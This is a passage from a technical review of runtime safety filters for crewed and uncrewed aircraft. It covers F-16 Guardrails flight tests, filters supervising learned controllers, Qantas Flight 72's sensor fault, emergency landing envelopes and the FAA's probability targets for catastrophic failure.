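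| Boundary and floor | Approached both at once, about 5 degrees nose-down | Both limits held |
| Boundary, altitude and load factor | Made repeated attempts, in one case over 10 minutes | Boundary and altitude limits held, with slight overshoots in load factor |

In the altitude test, w stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot pitched away from the ceiling, w fell quickly to zero. The filter therefore restricted movement towards the limit without trapping the aircraft there.

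The pilot had much less control at the airspace boundary. Once the aircraft was flying parallel to it, the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the restricted side for about 25 seconds. During that time w was close to 1, and the aircraft hardly rolled.

The tests with all three kinds of limit were the most demanding. In one, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it out of the restricted airspace, then returned control when the pilot turned away. The pilot then banked 75 degrees the other way and turned hard towards the boundary again with the nose down. The aircraft reached the floor as Guardrails was turning it away. The pilot pulled up sharply, and Guardrails allowed this but capped the command at 4 g.

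These results show that the method works on a real fighter against a determined pilot, which a simulation could not have established, but they provide little evidence of how rarely it fails. Even if the 14 test points were independent samples of normal operation, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19%, at 95% confidence. The argument for a lower rate depends on the theorem, which in turn depends on the model.

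### Why the load factor exceeded 4 g

Guardrails did not use blending for the load factor. It simply clamped the command between 0.2 and 4 g. In the model, the actual load factor N follows the commanded value u according to

$$\dot{N} = \frac{u - N}{\tau_z},$$

where τ_z is a time constant. N moves towards u and slows down as it gets closer, so it can never pass it. If the command stays at or below 4 g, so does the load factor.

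The real aircraft's response is more complex, and the measured load factor overshot the limit by fractions of a g. An underdamped response overshoots in this way. With a damping ratio of 0.7, a common target for control systems, a sudden command to go from 1 to 4 g produces a peak of about 4.14 g.

Singletary and colleagues suggest leaving a margin on the command, or using a better model and treating the load factor as part of the aircraft's state. In the example, clamping the command at 3.8 g would limit the peak to about 3.93 g, but the pilot would lose a little of the permitted range in slow manoeuvres, where the load factor doesn't overshoot.

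The load factor exceeded 4 g, so the state-wise constraint did not hold. The team reports a 100% success rate and describes the overshoots as minor, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep a pilot comfortable, since the pilot had asked for far more than 4 g. But a crew that chose 4 g because 4.1 g would damage something could not have relied on this version of the filter.

### Oscillation, early intervention and pilot authority

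When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. In the clearest example, this lasted about 50 seconds near the floor. As the aircraft descended, w rose and the backup raised the nose. The margin then grew, w fell, and the pilot's command pushed the nose down again.

The two commands do not necessarily settle into balance. Suppose the pilot asks for 0.2 g and the backup for 1.5 g. Level flight needs 1 g, which the blend produces when w is about 0.62. With β at 0.01 per foot, that corresponds to a margin of 49 feet. But the load factor affects altitude only by changing the aircraft's vertical speed. The aircraft can therefore reach the 49-foot margin while still descending, pass it, and then come back up too fast.

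The team could have reduced the oscillation by giving the backup more weight near the limit or by making the backup manoeuvre more forceful. Either change would have left the pilot with less control near the limit, and the team decided that keeping that control was more important.

Guardrails also began to intervene quite far from the floor. Raising β would delay the intervention. The backup's share of the command reaches 10% at a margin of 230 feet when β is 0.01 per foot, but not until 46 feet when β is 0.05. A higher β also makes w change more sharply as the margin shrinks. That could worsen the oscillation, so tuning β alone cannot easily solve both problems.

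Van Wijk and colleagues propose choosing w according to what the pilot is actually asking for. Their software considers points along the predicted backup path and works out how fast the margin at each point would change under the pilot's command and under the backup's. It then uses the smallest w that keeps every margin from shrinking too quickly. Suppose that at one point the pilot's command would shrink the margin by 30 feet a second, the backup would increase it by 10, and the filter permits a decrease of 10. Then

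$$-30(1-w) + 10w \ge -10,$$

which gives w = 0.5. If the pilot's command would shrink the margin by only 5 feet a second, w would be zero, even close to the limit.

A simple formula gives the answer, so the computer does not need to run an optimization. For an aircraft model with eight variables, it solves 24 differential equations instead of the full method's 72. In a simulated flight at 200 m/s with a controller that kept steering into an airspace boundary, the original blend switched w back and forth between 0 and 1 and rocked the wings, while the new version flew smoothly along the boundary.

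This was a simulation of one scenario, and an earlier comparison had the opposite result. In their work on racing drones, Singletary and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on a simulated pendulum. When they tuned the filters to let the pendulum approach its limit quickly, the one that searched for the nearest safe command oscillated and the blend did not. They attributed this to numerical instability in the optimization. So blending alone does not determine whether a filter oscillates. Tuning, the backup manoeuvre and how the computer solves the equations also matter.

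Both versions of the blend use the same w for roll and pitch. If the only danger is a boundary to the left and w is 0.9, the blend still lets through only 10% of the pilot's pitch command. Van Wijk and colleagues note that separate weights could perform better, but then no simple formula would give the answer.

### A learned controller in place of the pilot

Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI, but a human was flying in all of these tests. AI agents have since flown F-16s. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 autonomous intercepts by the VISTA, and DARPA (2026) describes another modified F-16 whose pilot can switch between human and AI control.

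In theory, the proof still holds if a neural network replaces the pilot, because it allows almost any command. The network's output only has to change smoothly enough with the aircraft's state, which is true of most networks that do not choose actions at random. In practice, a pilot near a limit can feel the aircraft resisting and ease off, while a policy trained without the filter might keep giving the same command for as long as its training favoured it. The oscillation near the floor could then last much longer than 50 seconds.

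An earlier study with some of the same researchers did put a filter around a learned controller, in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) builds a barrier function directly from the distance to a boundary or another aircraft, without a backup manoeuvre. Building the function this way required care.

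The first version of the filter limited how fast the aircraft could approach a boundary to γ times the remaining distance, where γ is a setting of the filter, not the discount factor. With γ = 0.1 per second, an aircraft flying straight at the boundary at 161 m/s has to be at least 1.6 kilometres away. At 100 metres, it can approach at no more than 10 m/s. A turn would solve the problem, but the formula had no term for bank angle, so the filter could adjust only acceleration and pitch. It made the simulated aircraft slow down and stop in front of the boundary. No fixed-wing aircraft could fly this manoeuvre, but it met the filter's condition because the simplified model had no minimum speed.

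The second version added the turn rate:

$$h = h_e - \frac{(\omega_s - \omega)^2}{2\mu},$$

where h_e is the first version's barrier function, ω is the present turn rate, ω_s is a turn rate that would be safe, and μ is a positive constant. The barrier function now falls when the aircraft is not turning as it should, so the filter has a reason to roll the aircraft. In simulation, the aircraft avoided another aircraft and then turned to stay clear of two boundaries.

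The team then tested this version on a detailed model of the VISTA built from flight data. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated aircraft, holding a given altitude, heading and speed. When the simulated aircraft headed towards another, the filter changed the network's commands and prevented a collision.

The test shows that a filter designed on a simple aircraft model can supervise a learned controller in a much more realistic simulation. But it covered a single encounter, and the network's only task was to fly straight and level, which did not require it to work against the filter. The proof also did not include limits on the controls, so Molnar and colleagues tuned the filter until the simulated aircraft stayed within its limits on load factor, angle of attack and control movement. They suggested backup manoeuvres as a way to include such limits in the proof,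 and the flight tests later used this approach.

### Learning in flight behind a filter

*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, from September 2026, describes a small drone whose controller must adapt during flight because its aerodynamic model is partly wrong. A conventional controller flies the drone, and a network trained by reinforcement learning adjusts a set of corrections to the model. The network's weights stay fixed. A filter then checks the control-surface commands and keeps bank and pitch within 30 degrees and the rotation rates within their own limits.

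The filter has to allow for errors in the model without being too cautious. It uses an observer, which compares the drone's measured rotation with the model's prediction and estimates the difference. If the true difference changes by at most D per second and the observer corrects itself at a rate L, the error in the estimate eventually settles at or below

$$\frac{D}{L}.$$

Suppose the unexplained angular acceleration can change by up to 10 degrees per second squared each second, and L is 20 per second. The filter then needs a margin for an error of 0.5 degrees per second squared, plus extra margin at the start while the estimate settles. Without the observer, it would need a margin for the largest possible model error.

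The guarantee assumes that D is known and that the control surfaces can counteract the error. But part of the model error is proportional to how far the control surfaces have moved, so it changes faster when they move faster. A network that commanded abrupt movements could therefore make the true D larger than the assumed value.

The filter also interfered with the adaptation. Suppose the guidance system commands 40 degrees of bank and the filter holds the drone at 30. The 10-degree shortfall looks like an error in the aerodynamic model, so the network keeps increasing its corrections to remove it. In a simulation, the corrections grew until they reached their maximum permitted values. The authors warn that this could make the drone less stable.

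The solution subtracts the filter's intervention from the motion that the network is meant to reproduce. When the filter holds the bank at 30 degrees, the target changes accordingly, so the network responds only to real errors in the model. The method adapts an older technique for control surfaces that have reached the end of their travel.

In the published test, the simulated drone made two large heading changes, climbed from 500 to 750 metres and accelerated from 30 to 40 m/s. The conventional controller alone followed pitch commands poorly and exceeded the bank limit. With the learned corrections and the filter, the drone followed safe commands accurately and stayed within its limits when commands were unsafe. This was one simulated flight, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it might fail. The problem it exposed is probably more general, because any controller that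 adapts in flight could adapt to a filter's intervention as if the aircraft itself had changed.

### A recovery manoeuvre learned from experience

In all these designs, engineers wrote the safety function, and learning affected only the controller it supervised. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace instead trained a network to fly the recovery itself for the Hürjet, a jet trainer.

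Conventional ground collision avoidance systems compare the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If they predict a collision, they roll the wings level and pull up. Singletary and colleagues say flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in the F-16, partly because high loads can make pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented. Sevgili and colleagues cite research in which most pilots trusted such a system, although researchers in one study warned that novices might become complacent.

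A wings-level pull-up is easy to predict, but it isn't always the best escape. If a mountain is directly ahead and a valley lies to one side, turning into the valley may need less room. The Hürjet system is meant to find such routes. Its network receives the aircraft's motion and a 16-by-16 grid of distances to the terrain ahead, which the software calculates from a stored map. Three more measurements cover the ground below. The network controls the ailerons and the elevator.

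Training flights began 750 to 2,000 metres from a collision, or roughly 4 to 10 seconds at 200 m/s. A collision and an excessive negative load factor each carried a penalty of 250 points, equal to the greatest reward for a perfect flight. The network earned reward for level flight only when there was no terrain within 10 seconds on its path.

This is a fixed penalty like those described at the start, so a policy can still earn a higher average reward if it sometimes crashes. Even if a collision also loses all the positive reward, crashing on 1% of flights lowers the average reward by only 5 points, or 2% of the maximum.

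Sevgili and colleagues tried several designs. A single distance measurement straight ahead was not enough for the network to find an escape route, and a 3-by-5 grid did better. The 16-by-16 grid, with a network layer designed for images, worked best. Adding a memory of earlier measurements did not help as much as the team had hoped.

The evidence for these conclusions is graphs of simulated recoveries and the opinions of experts from the company. The paper gives no collision rate and no comparison with a conventional system over the same terrain. The published results cannot support its conclusion that AI makes the system more reliable, but they do show that a network can learn plausible recoveries from a compact description of the terrain.

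There is also no theorem guaranteeing safety. The theorem behind Guardrails would not apply as it stands, because it assumes that the backup manoeuvre is safe, and a learned manoeuvre could work in thousands of valleys and fail in the next one. If the network provides the backup and is also the only check on whether the backup will work, safety is not guaranteed.

Checking each learned recovery in simulation first, as Yun and colleagues did for their quadrotor, is one way to restore it. For the Hürjet, the software could simulate the network's escape over the stored terrain and require it to end in a level circle above the surrounding peaks. The pilot would keep control as long as the next state still had an escape that passed this check. Otherwise, the aircraft would begin the last escape that had passed. A 10-second prediction at 50 steps a second would need 500 evaluations of the network,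 and the system would have to repeat the prediction continually.

With such a check, the guarantee would depend on the aircraft model, the navigation data and the terrain map, not on the network. If the map showed a ridge 50 metres lower than it was, the software could approve an escape manoeuvre that would hit the ridge.

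## Emergencies in which limits conflict or sensors mislead

A safety filter that works as designed can still make an emergency worse. If an aircraft cannot land without briefly breaking a limit, a filter that never allows a breach prevents the landing. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for an airliner that loses all engine power just before touchdown.

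### Landing without engine power

The study sorts flight conditions into three grades instead of ranking a list of separate limits. In its example, the grades differ only in airspeed:

| Grade | Airspeed | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 66 to 79 m/s | No restriction |
| Degraded | 61 to 66 or 79 to 84 m/s | Allowed within a budget |
| Critical | Below 61 or above 84 m/s | Forbidden |

Flying in the degraded range wears the aircraft and reduces its margin before a stall or structural damage, but does not cause immediate failure. The descent may never be steeper than 3 degrees. At touchdown, the speed must be nominal and the aircraft must sink at no more than 0.91 m/s.

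The aircraft model comes from an earlier paper, *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025). It represents a 60,000-kilogram DC-9-30 as a point with an airspeed, flight-path angle and altitude. The pilot controls only the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Wind can push the aircraft forwards or backwards with up to 10,000 newtons of force.

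Each second in the degraded range has a cost that rises with the distance x, in m/s, from the nominal range:

$$\ell = 1 - e^{-Kx/5}.$$

A larger K makes the rule stricter. With K = 2, flying 1 m/s outside the nominal range adds 0.33 per second to the cost, and flying 5 m/s outside adds 0.86. A budget of Q = 5 would therefore allow about 15 seconds at 1 m/s outside the range or 6 seconds at 5 m/s outside. With Q = 0, the nominal range becomes a hard limit.

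The method treats the landing as a game in which the wind does its worst and the pilot responds as well as possible. For each starting state s, it computes

$$V(s,Q) = \max_{\text{wind}}\,\min_{\text{pilot}}\,\min_{\tau}\,\max\{e_{\text{crit}},\; C - Q,\; e_{\text{nom}},\; e_{\text{land}}\}.$$

Here τ is the time of touchdown, e_crit is the furthest the aircraft has strayed into the critical region by then, and C is its accumulated cost. The other two terms measure how far the aircraft is from the nominal range and from an acceptable touchdown at time τ. If V is zero or less, all four conditions hold and the pilot can land safely whatever the modelled wind does. The states where V is zero or less form the emergency landing envelope. To calculate it, the software adds the remaining budget to the state, like the tally described earlier for a quadrotor.

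In the 2025 paper, with the nominal range as a hard limit and a slightly narrower speed range, a safe landing was guaranteed only from about 22 metres or lower. In the 2026 study, Mballo and colleagues set Q to 5 and looked for the least strict cost that kept the envelope to 35% of the degraded region. The highest altitude from which a landing was guaranteed was then 33.46 metres. On a 3-degree descent at 75 m/s, the extra 11 metres are about three seconds of flight.

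The relaxed limit helps aircraft that are already flying too fast when the engines fail, so its benefit is narrower than these altitudes suggest. At 30 metres, every state in the envelope is in the degraded region, so an aircraft flying at a normal speed there has no guaranteed landing with any of the settings shown. This is probably because of drag. On a 3-degree descent without thrust, an aircraft keeps its speed only if its lift is about 19 times its drag, which no airliner achieves on approach, so a landing from higher up has to start faster.

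The 35% requirement removes states from the envelope, but an aircraft whose engines fail in one of those states still has to land. Mballo and colleagues suggest measuring safety by the worst landing path instead of the size of the envelope. The touchdown limit might also need its own grade, since a crew with no better option would accept damaged landing gear. The guarantee covers only modest winds, because a force of 10,000 newtons changes this aircraft's speed by just 1.7 m/s in ten seconds.

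### Three limits that cannot all hold

Limits can conflict in normal flight too. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 200 m/s, exactly at its floor, when air traffic control closes the airspace 2.2 kilometres ahead. The crew has set a load-factor limit of 2 g. A level turn at 2 g has a radius of 2.35 kilometres, so even if the aircraft banks instantly, it crosses the boundary. Climbing first would leave less lift for the turn. At this speed, the aircraft has to break one of the three limits:

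| Limit broken | Manoeuvre | Size of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Tighter level turn | 2.11 g instead of 2 g |
| Boundary | Level turn at 2 g | About 150 metres |
| Floor | Steeper bank at 2 g, with too little upward lift to stay level | About 450 metres, including the height needed to level off |

A filter that treats all three limits as hard has no permitted command. This problem did not arise in the F-16's combined-limit tests because a turn that met every limit was still available when the filter began to act.

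The smallest breach is not always the best choice. If the crew chose the 2 g limit for passenger comfort, pulling 2.11 g is clearly better than crossing the boundary. If they chose it because they suspect wing damage, crossing the boundary may be safer, provided there is no traffic beyond it. The filter has the numbers but not the reasons for them, so someone has to specify the order in which limits may be broken.

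### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, attributes both movements to software that lowers the nose when the angle of attack is too high.

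Three units supplied the angle of attack. For most measurements, the flight computers used the median of three values, which a single faulty unit can barely affect. For the angle of attack, they averaged the readings from units 1 and 2, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage and a sideslip could distort both readings. If the reading from unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third.

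Unit 1 began to send brief false values. One of these spikes started the 1.2-second hold, and another was present when the hold ended. The computers averaged a false reading of 50.6 degrees with a correct one of 2.3 degrees and got about 26 degrees. They responded with 10 degrees of nose-down elevator, 4 from stall protection and 6 from a correction for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed.

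For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and descended 690 feet before the captain returned it to its cruising altitude. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The ATSB counted at least 119 injured people, 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the sidestick again had no effect, for about 2.8 seconds.

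This was conventional software, not a learned controller, and it responded as its designers intended for an angle of attack of 26 degrees. The problem was that the real angle was close to 2 degrees. A filter can enforce a limit only on the state it estimates, ŝ, and not on the true state s. In terms of a barrier function, it ensures that

$$h(\hat{s}) \ge 0,$$

which implies h(s) ≥ 0 only if the estimate is good enough. When it isn't, the response that prevents a breach in the estimated state can be dangerous in the real one. Lowering the nose prevents a stall, but on Flight 72 there was no stall to prevent.

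A safety margin can compensate for small errors. If the measured angle may be 1 degree too low, an engineer can make the software act 1 degree earlier. But acting earlier also makthe software more likely to respond to a falsely high reading, and no practical margin covers an error of 24 degrees, so large errors require a check on the data itself.

Plausible errors are the hardest to catch. A larger error would have caused a weaker pitch-down, because a computed angle above 30 degrees would have switched the system to a mode without stall protection, leaving only the 6-degree correction.

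The designers had also restricted stall protection near the ground. Below 500 feet, it acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for 2 seconds. The computers rejected a unit that disagreed with the others for more than 1 second, so false spikes from one unit could not trigger the protection at that height.

Flight 72 was the only known case of this fault causing a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and Airbus redesigned the software. One such accident does not justify removing a protection against real stalls, but it shows that a proof about the filter is not enough if it assumes correct measurements. A filter around a neural network would have the same weakness. In the F-16's blend of commands, for example, a margin wrongly calculated as zero would give the backup manoeuvre full control.

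### The pilot's authority in an emergency

Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating and flight rules in that part of the code, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The regulator can ask for a written report afterwards. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), from the Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended one.

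A pilot may lawfully descend through an assigned floor to avoid a collision, but a filter that enforces the floor absolutely will prevent it. The rule that permits this descent gives the authority to the pilot, not to the software. Automatically relaxing a limit is therefore easier to defend if the pilot approved the limits' order of priority before the flight and can still overrule the software.

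### Three ways to relax a limit

Engineers can allow only the pilot to lift a limit, set a fixed order in which limits give way, or give each breach a penalty that the controller weighs against reward.

| Design | When limits conflict | When a sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pilot can lift a limit | The filter may have no permitted command until the pilot acts | The pilot can switch off the protection, if there is time to recognise the fault |
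| Limits yield in a fixed order | The lowest-ranked limit gives way first | The filter may give up real limits to satisfy a false reading |
| Each breach has a penalty | The controller chooses the cheapest combination of breaches | The controller weighs a false breach as if it were real |

If only the pilot can lift a limit, its guarantee holds in full until the pilot does so. The pilot can also use information that the software lacks, as the captain of Flight 72 did with the standby instruments. But the crew had only two minutes between the first false data and the first pitch-down. Switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit would have prevented the pitch-down, but the ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to do this, because no message or procedure called for it. When a similar fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew had a new procedure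 from Airbus and switched off the air data after 28 seconds.

A fixed order works much faster. If e₁ is the size of the breach of the most important limit, e₂ that of the next, and so on, the software solves

$$\text{minimize } e_1, \quad \text{then } e_2 \text{ with } e_1 \text{ fixed}, \quad \text{then } e_3 \text{ with } e_1 \text{ and } e_2 \text{ fixed},$$

and considers reward only after that. In the example with three limits, a crew worried about wing damage could rank load factor first, the floor second and the boundary third. The aircraft would then turn at 2 g and cross the boundary by about 150 metres.

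Mballo and colleagues describe a similar approach in existing filters, which keep high-priority limits hard and add "slack variables" to the others. These variables let the optimizer break the lower-priority limits, with a penalty, when it has no other solution. Slack lets the optimizer find a command, but unlike the budget Q, it does not by itself cap the total breach over a whole landing.

Ranking the limits would not have helped Flight 72, because avoiding a stall would normally rank near the top, and the response to the false reading would have overridden almost everything else. The response to one limit can also push an aircraft towards another. In another incident the ATSB investigated, an aircraft went very rapidly from flying too fast to being close to a stall. Its software then retracted the speed brakes and locked the engines at take-off thrust, which would be the wrong response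 to excessive speed.

Penalties always produce a decision, but the limit that the controller protects can change with speed. Suppose a controller loses 1 point for each metre beyond the boundary and 1,000 points for each g above the load limit. The tighter turn loses 106 points and crossing the boundary loses 154, so the controller overloads the wing. Raising the load penalty to 2,000 points per g reverses the choice at 200 m/s, where an extra 0.1 g loses 200 points but tightens the turn by only about 150 metres. At 300 m/s the same 0.1 g tightens the turn by about 330 metres, so the controller overloads the wing again. An engineer who wants the load limit always to come first would have to find weights that work at every speed, and a large enough reward could still outweigh them.

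A system can combine a fixed order of priority among limits with a pilot override. The order determines what the software does when limits conflict and there is no time to ask the pilot, while the override lets a pilot who has recognised a fault stop the software from acting on false data. For any limit that protects life on a crewed aircraft, this combination is more defensible than penalties.

### A budget for each landing

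The emergency landing budget resembles the budget in a CMDP, but Q applies to each landing, under the worst wind in the model, instead of to the average. With a cost of 1 for each second in the degraded range and a budget of 5, no landing may spend more than 5 seconds in that range. A constraint on the expected cost would allow a landing to spend 50 seconds there if nine others spent none, because the average would still be 5.

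The ranked rule also keeps the critical region off limits, however much of the budget is left. If an engineer instead used a single average budget for both regions and gave each critical second a weight of 10, the policy could spend half a second per landing in the critical region and still comply.

The other difference is what the aircraft gains from a breach. A CMDP policy would use its budget on anything that earns reward, such as landing sooner, whereas the budget in the emergency landing study is meant to make a safe landing possible from more states. Even so, a fixed budget of 5 would allow some degraded flight that the landing does not need. To prevent this, the software could grant only the smallest budget with which the aircraft can land from each state, which Mballo and colleagues also identify in the 2025 paper. An aircraft that could land entirely within its nominal range would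 then receive a budget of zero.

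## The certification target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

A landing budget that holds against the worst wind in a model can still fail in a stronger wind, and aviation regulators accept residual risks of this kind, so arguably no flight limit is truly hard. A certified safety target resembles a CMDP budget with a much smaller number, because the target is an average. But certification also restricts how a system may fail and what evidence can support the number.

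### Severity and probability

The main American rule on system failures in large passenger aeroplanes is 14 CFR 25.1309, which regulators revised in FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule ranks failure conditions by severity and requires the worst ones to be the rarest. It describes the permitted frequency in words, such as "extremely improbable". The accompanying guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, or FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), adds numbers:

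| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ |

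The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours as a share of a larger objective. That objective is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may contribute at most one accident in a billion hours.

The FAA defines the average as the predicted number of failures over the operating life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by their total flight hours. In a CMDP, this is an undiscounted expected cost with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so low-risk flights can offset high-risk ones.

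The guidance does limit some of this offsetting. Suppose a failure is dangerous only in the last minute before touchdown. On a ten-hour flight, an ordinary hourly average would allow a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight. When a failure is dangerous only in certain phases, the FAA instead applies the 10⁻⁹ limit to each flight, however long the cruise lasts.

### What separates the target from a CMDP budget

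The training targets are far looser than the certification figure. The Crazyflie's 5% limit for ten seconds of flight amounts to about 18 breaches an hour, which is 18 billion times the catastrophic target. That comparison exaggerates the danger, since a small drone passing too close to a wall doesn't kill anyone.

The numbers also cover different events. The target of 10⁻⁹ limits failures and errors, whereas a CMDP budget also permits breaches by a policy that is working as trained. The drone that crossed a ridge on 10% of flights had no fault. Under 25.1309, equipment that could reduce safety if it functioned improperly must perform as intended in the aircraft's operating conditions. Designers do trade safety against cost, because they can stop adding redundancy once they meet the target, but they don't design a certified system to accept a catastrophic outcome on some flights in exchange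 for more reward.

A CMDP has no equivalent of the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Engineers have to assume that any one component will fail during a flight, unless any experienced person would agree that the failure would not occur. They may not use a probability calculation to justify that exception. Several failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

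The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic could disqualify some learned controllers that depend on a safety filter. When Yun and colleagues switched off their quadrotor's filter, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling on every flight. If a passenger aircraft depended on its filter as heavily, and crossing a limit would destroy it, losing the filter would be catastrophic by itself. The design would then break the rule even if the filter failed once in ten billion hours. The designer would need a second, independent filter or a policy that rarely needed one.

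A filter can also fail without anyone noticing, because the aircraft flies normally until the policy commands something unsafe. The FAA has a separate requirement for catastrophes that need two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability of the hidden failure must be at most 1 in 1,000. While it is present, the chance of the second failure must be "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The applicant must also show that further protection is impractical. If the filter can fail this way, the policy by itself may cause a catastrophe no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

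### Which breaches would be catastrophic

Most breaches of a pilot-set limit would not kill anyone. An applicant would have to agree each classification with the regulator, but the definitions suggest the following:

| Breach | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Ten metres above a ceiling in empty airspace | No safety effect or minor |
| Several hundred metres above a ceiling, into airspace that other traffic is using | Major or hazardous, or catastrophic if a collision is a foreseeable result |
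| Descent through a floor just above mountains | Catastrophic |
| 2.1 g when the crew chose 2 g for comfort | Minor |
| A sudden pitch-down that throws passengers to the ceiling | Hazardous |
| A load that breaks the wing | Catastrophic |

The airframe has a structural margin that covers small breaches of the load-factor limit but not the largest ones. Designers normally make the structure withstand 1.5 times the highest load they expect in service, so a wing designed for 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g. A brief pull to 2.6 g might require an inspection but should not break the wing.

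The class also depends on why the crew set the limit, as in the earlier 2 g example, so the software's designer has to assume the worse case or let the crew mark a limit as critical. Training to an average may well be good enough for comfort limits. The FAA does not require a numerical analysis for minor failure conditions.

### How much testing the target would need

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

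$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, as in the test of a trained quadrotor policy from 1,000 starting states, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The approximation works best for large samples. For the 14 test points on the F-16, it gives an upper limit of 21% instead of the exact 19%.

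At a failure rate of r per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−rT), so T hours without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/T on the rate. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, 1,000 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Short trials add little, since 1,000 ten-second trials without a failure total 2.8 hours and bound the rate only at about one failure an hour.

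In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) say autonomous control could require even more testing, hundreds of billions of hours. The test conditions would also have to match those in service, and retraining the network could invalidate the hours already flown.

### Proof, rare-event simulation and architecture

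A proof removes the need to sample every command that a policy might give. For a filter like Yun and colleagues', the theorem covers any network, so the remaining risk comes from its assumptions:

$$\Pr[\text{breach}] \le \Pr[\text{at least one assumption is false}].$$

An engineer still has to show that the model, sensors, processor and software are reliable enough. In the earlier example of normally distributed gusts, a margin of six standard deviations left a 0.02% chance of a breach per hour. Reducing that chance to 10⁻⁹ would take a margin of about 7.7 standard deviations. No set of wind measurements is large enough to confirm that gusts follow a normal distribution that far from the mean.

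Certification makes this problem easier to manage. When engineers show that equipment performs as intended, the FAA requires them to consider outside conditions, such as turbulence, only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent establish. They can therefore design for a specified maximum gust. The aircraft may still meet a stronger one, but the regulator has accepted that limit.

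Rare-event simulation estimates small probabilities without waiting for the event to happen by chance. In one method, importance sampling, the simulator makes strong gusts more common than they really are and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If x_i is the weather in run i, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)},$$

where F_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, f is the real probability density of that weather, and g is the density used in the simulator.

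Another method, splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages. Suppose an aircraft has to pass through nine increasingly dangerous altitude bands before it hits something, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each band. The probability of a collision is then 10⁻⁹. The simulator can run 1,000 flights per stage, starting each stage from flights that completed the previous one, so 9,000 partial flights give an estimate. Neither method corrects errors in the simulator, and both can miss a failure that develops in an unexpected way, such as a software fault that goes straight from normal flight to a full nose-down command.

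Architecture helps by dividing the target among independent parts. Suppose a filter fails silently once in a million hours and maintenance staff test it every ten hours. A failure then stays hidden for five hours on average, so the chance that the filter is out of action at any given moment is 5 in a million. If the policy would cause a catastrophe without it once in 100,000 hours, the combined rate is

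$$5 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-5} = 5 \times 10^{-11} \text{ per hour}.$$

If the policy flew 300,000 hours without a failure, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most one in 100,000 hours. A large simulation campaign could run that many hours, but the strength of the evidence would depend on how realistic the simulator was.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one filter failure in 100 has a cause that also makes the policy misbehave, such as a false airspeed reading, that cause alone gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. The FAA's list of common causes includes sensors that supply several systems and errors in requirements and design. The FAA also warns that numerical analysis alone is usually insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable.

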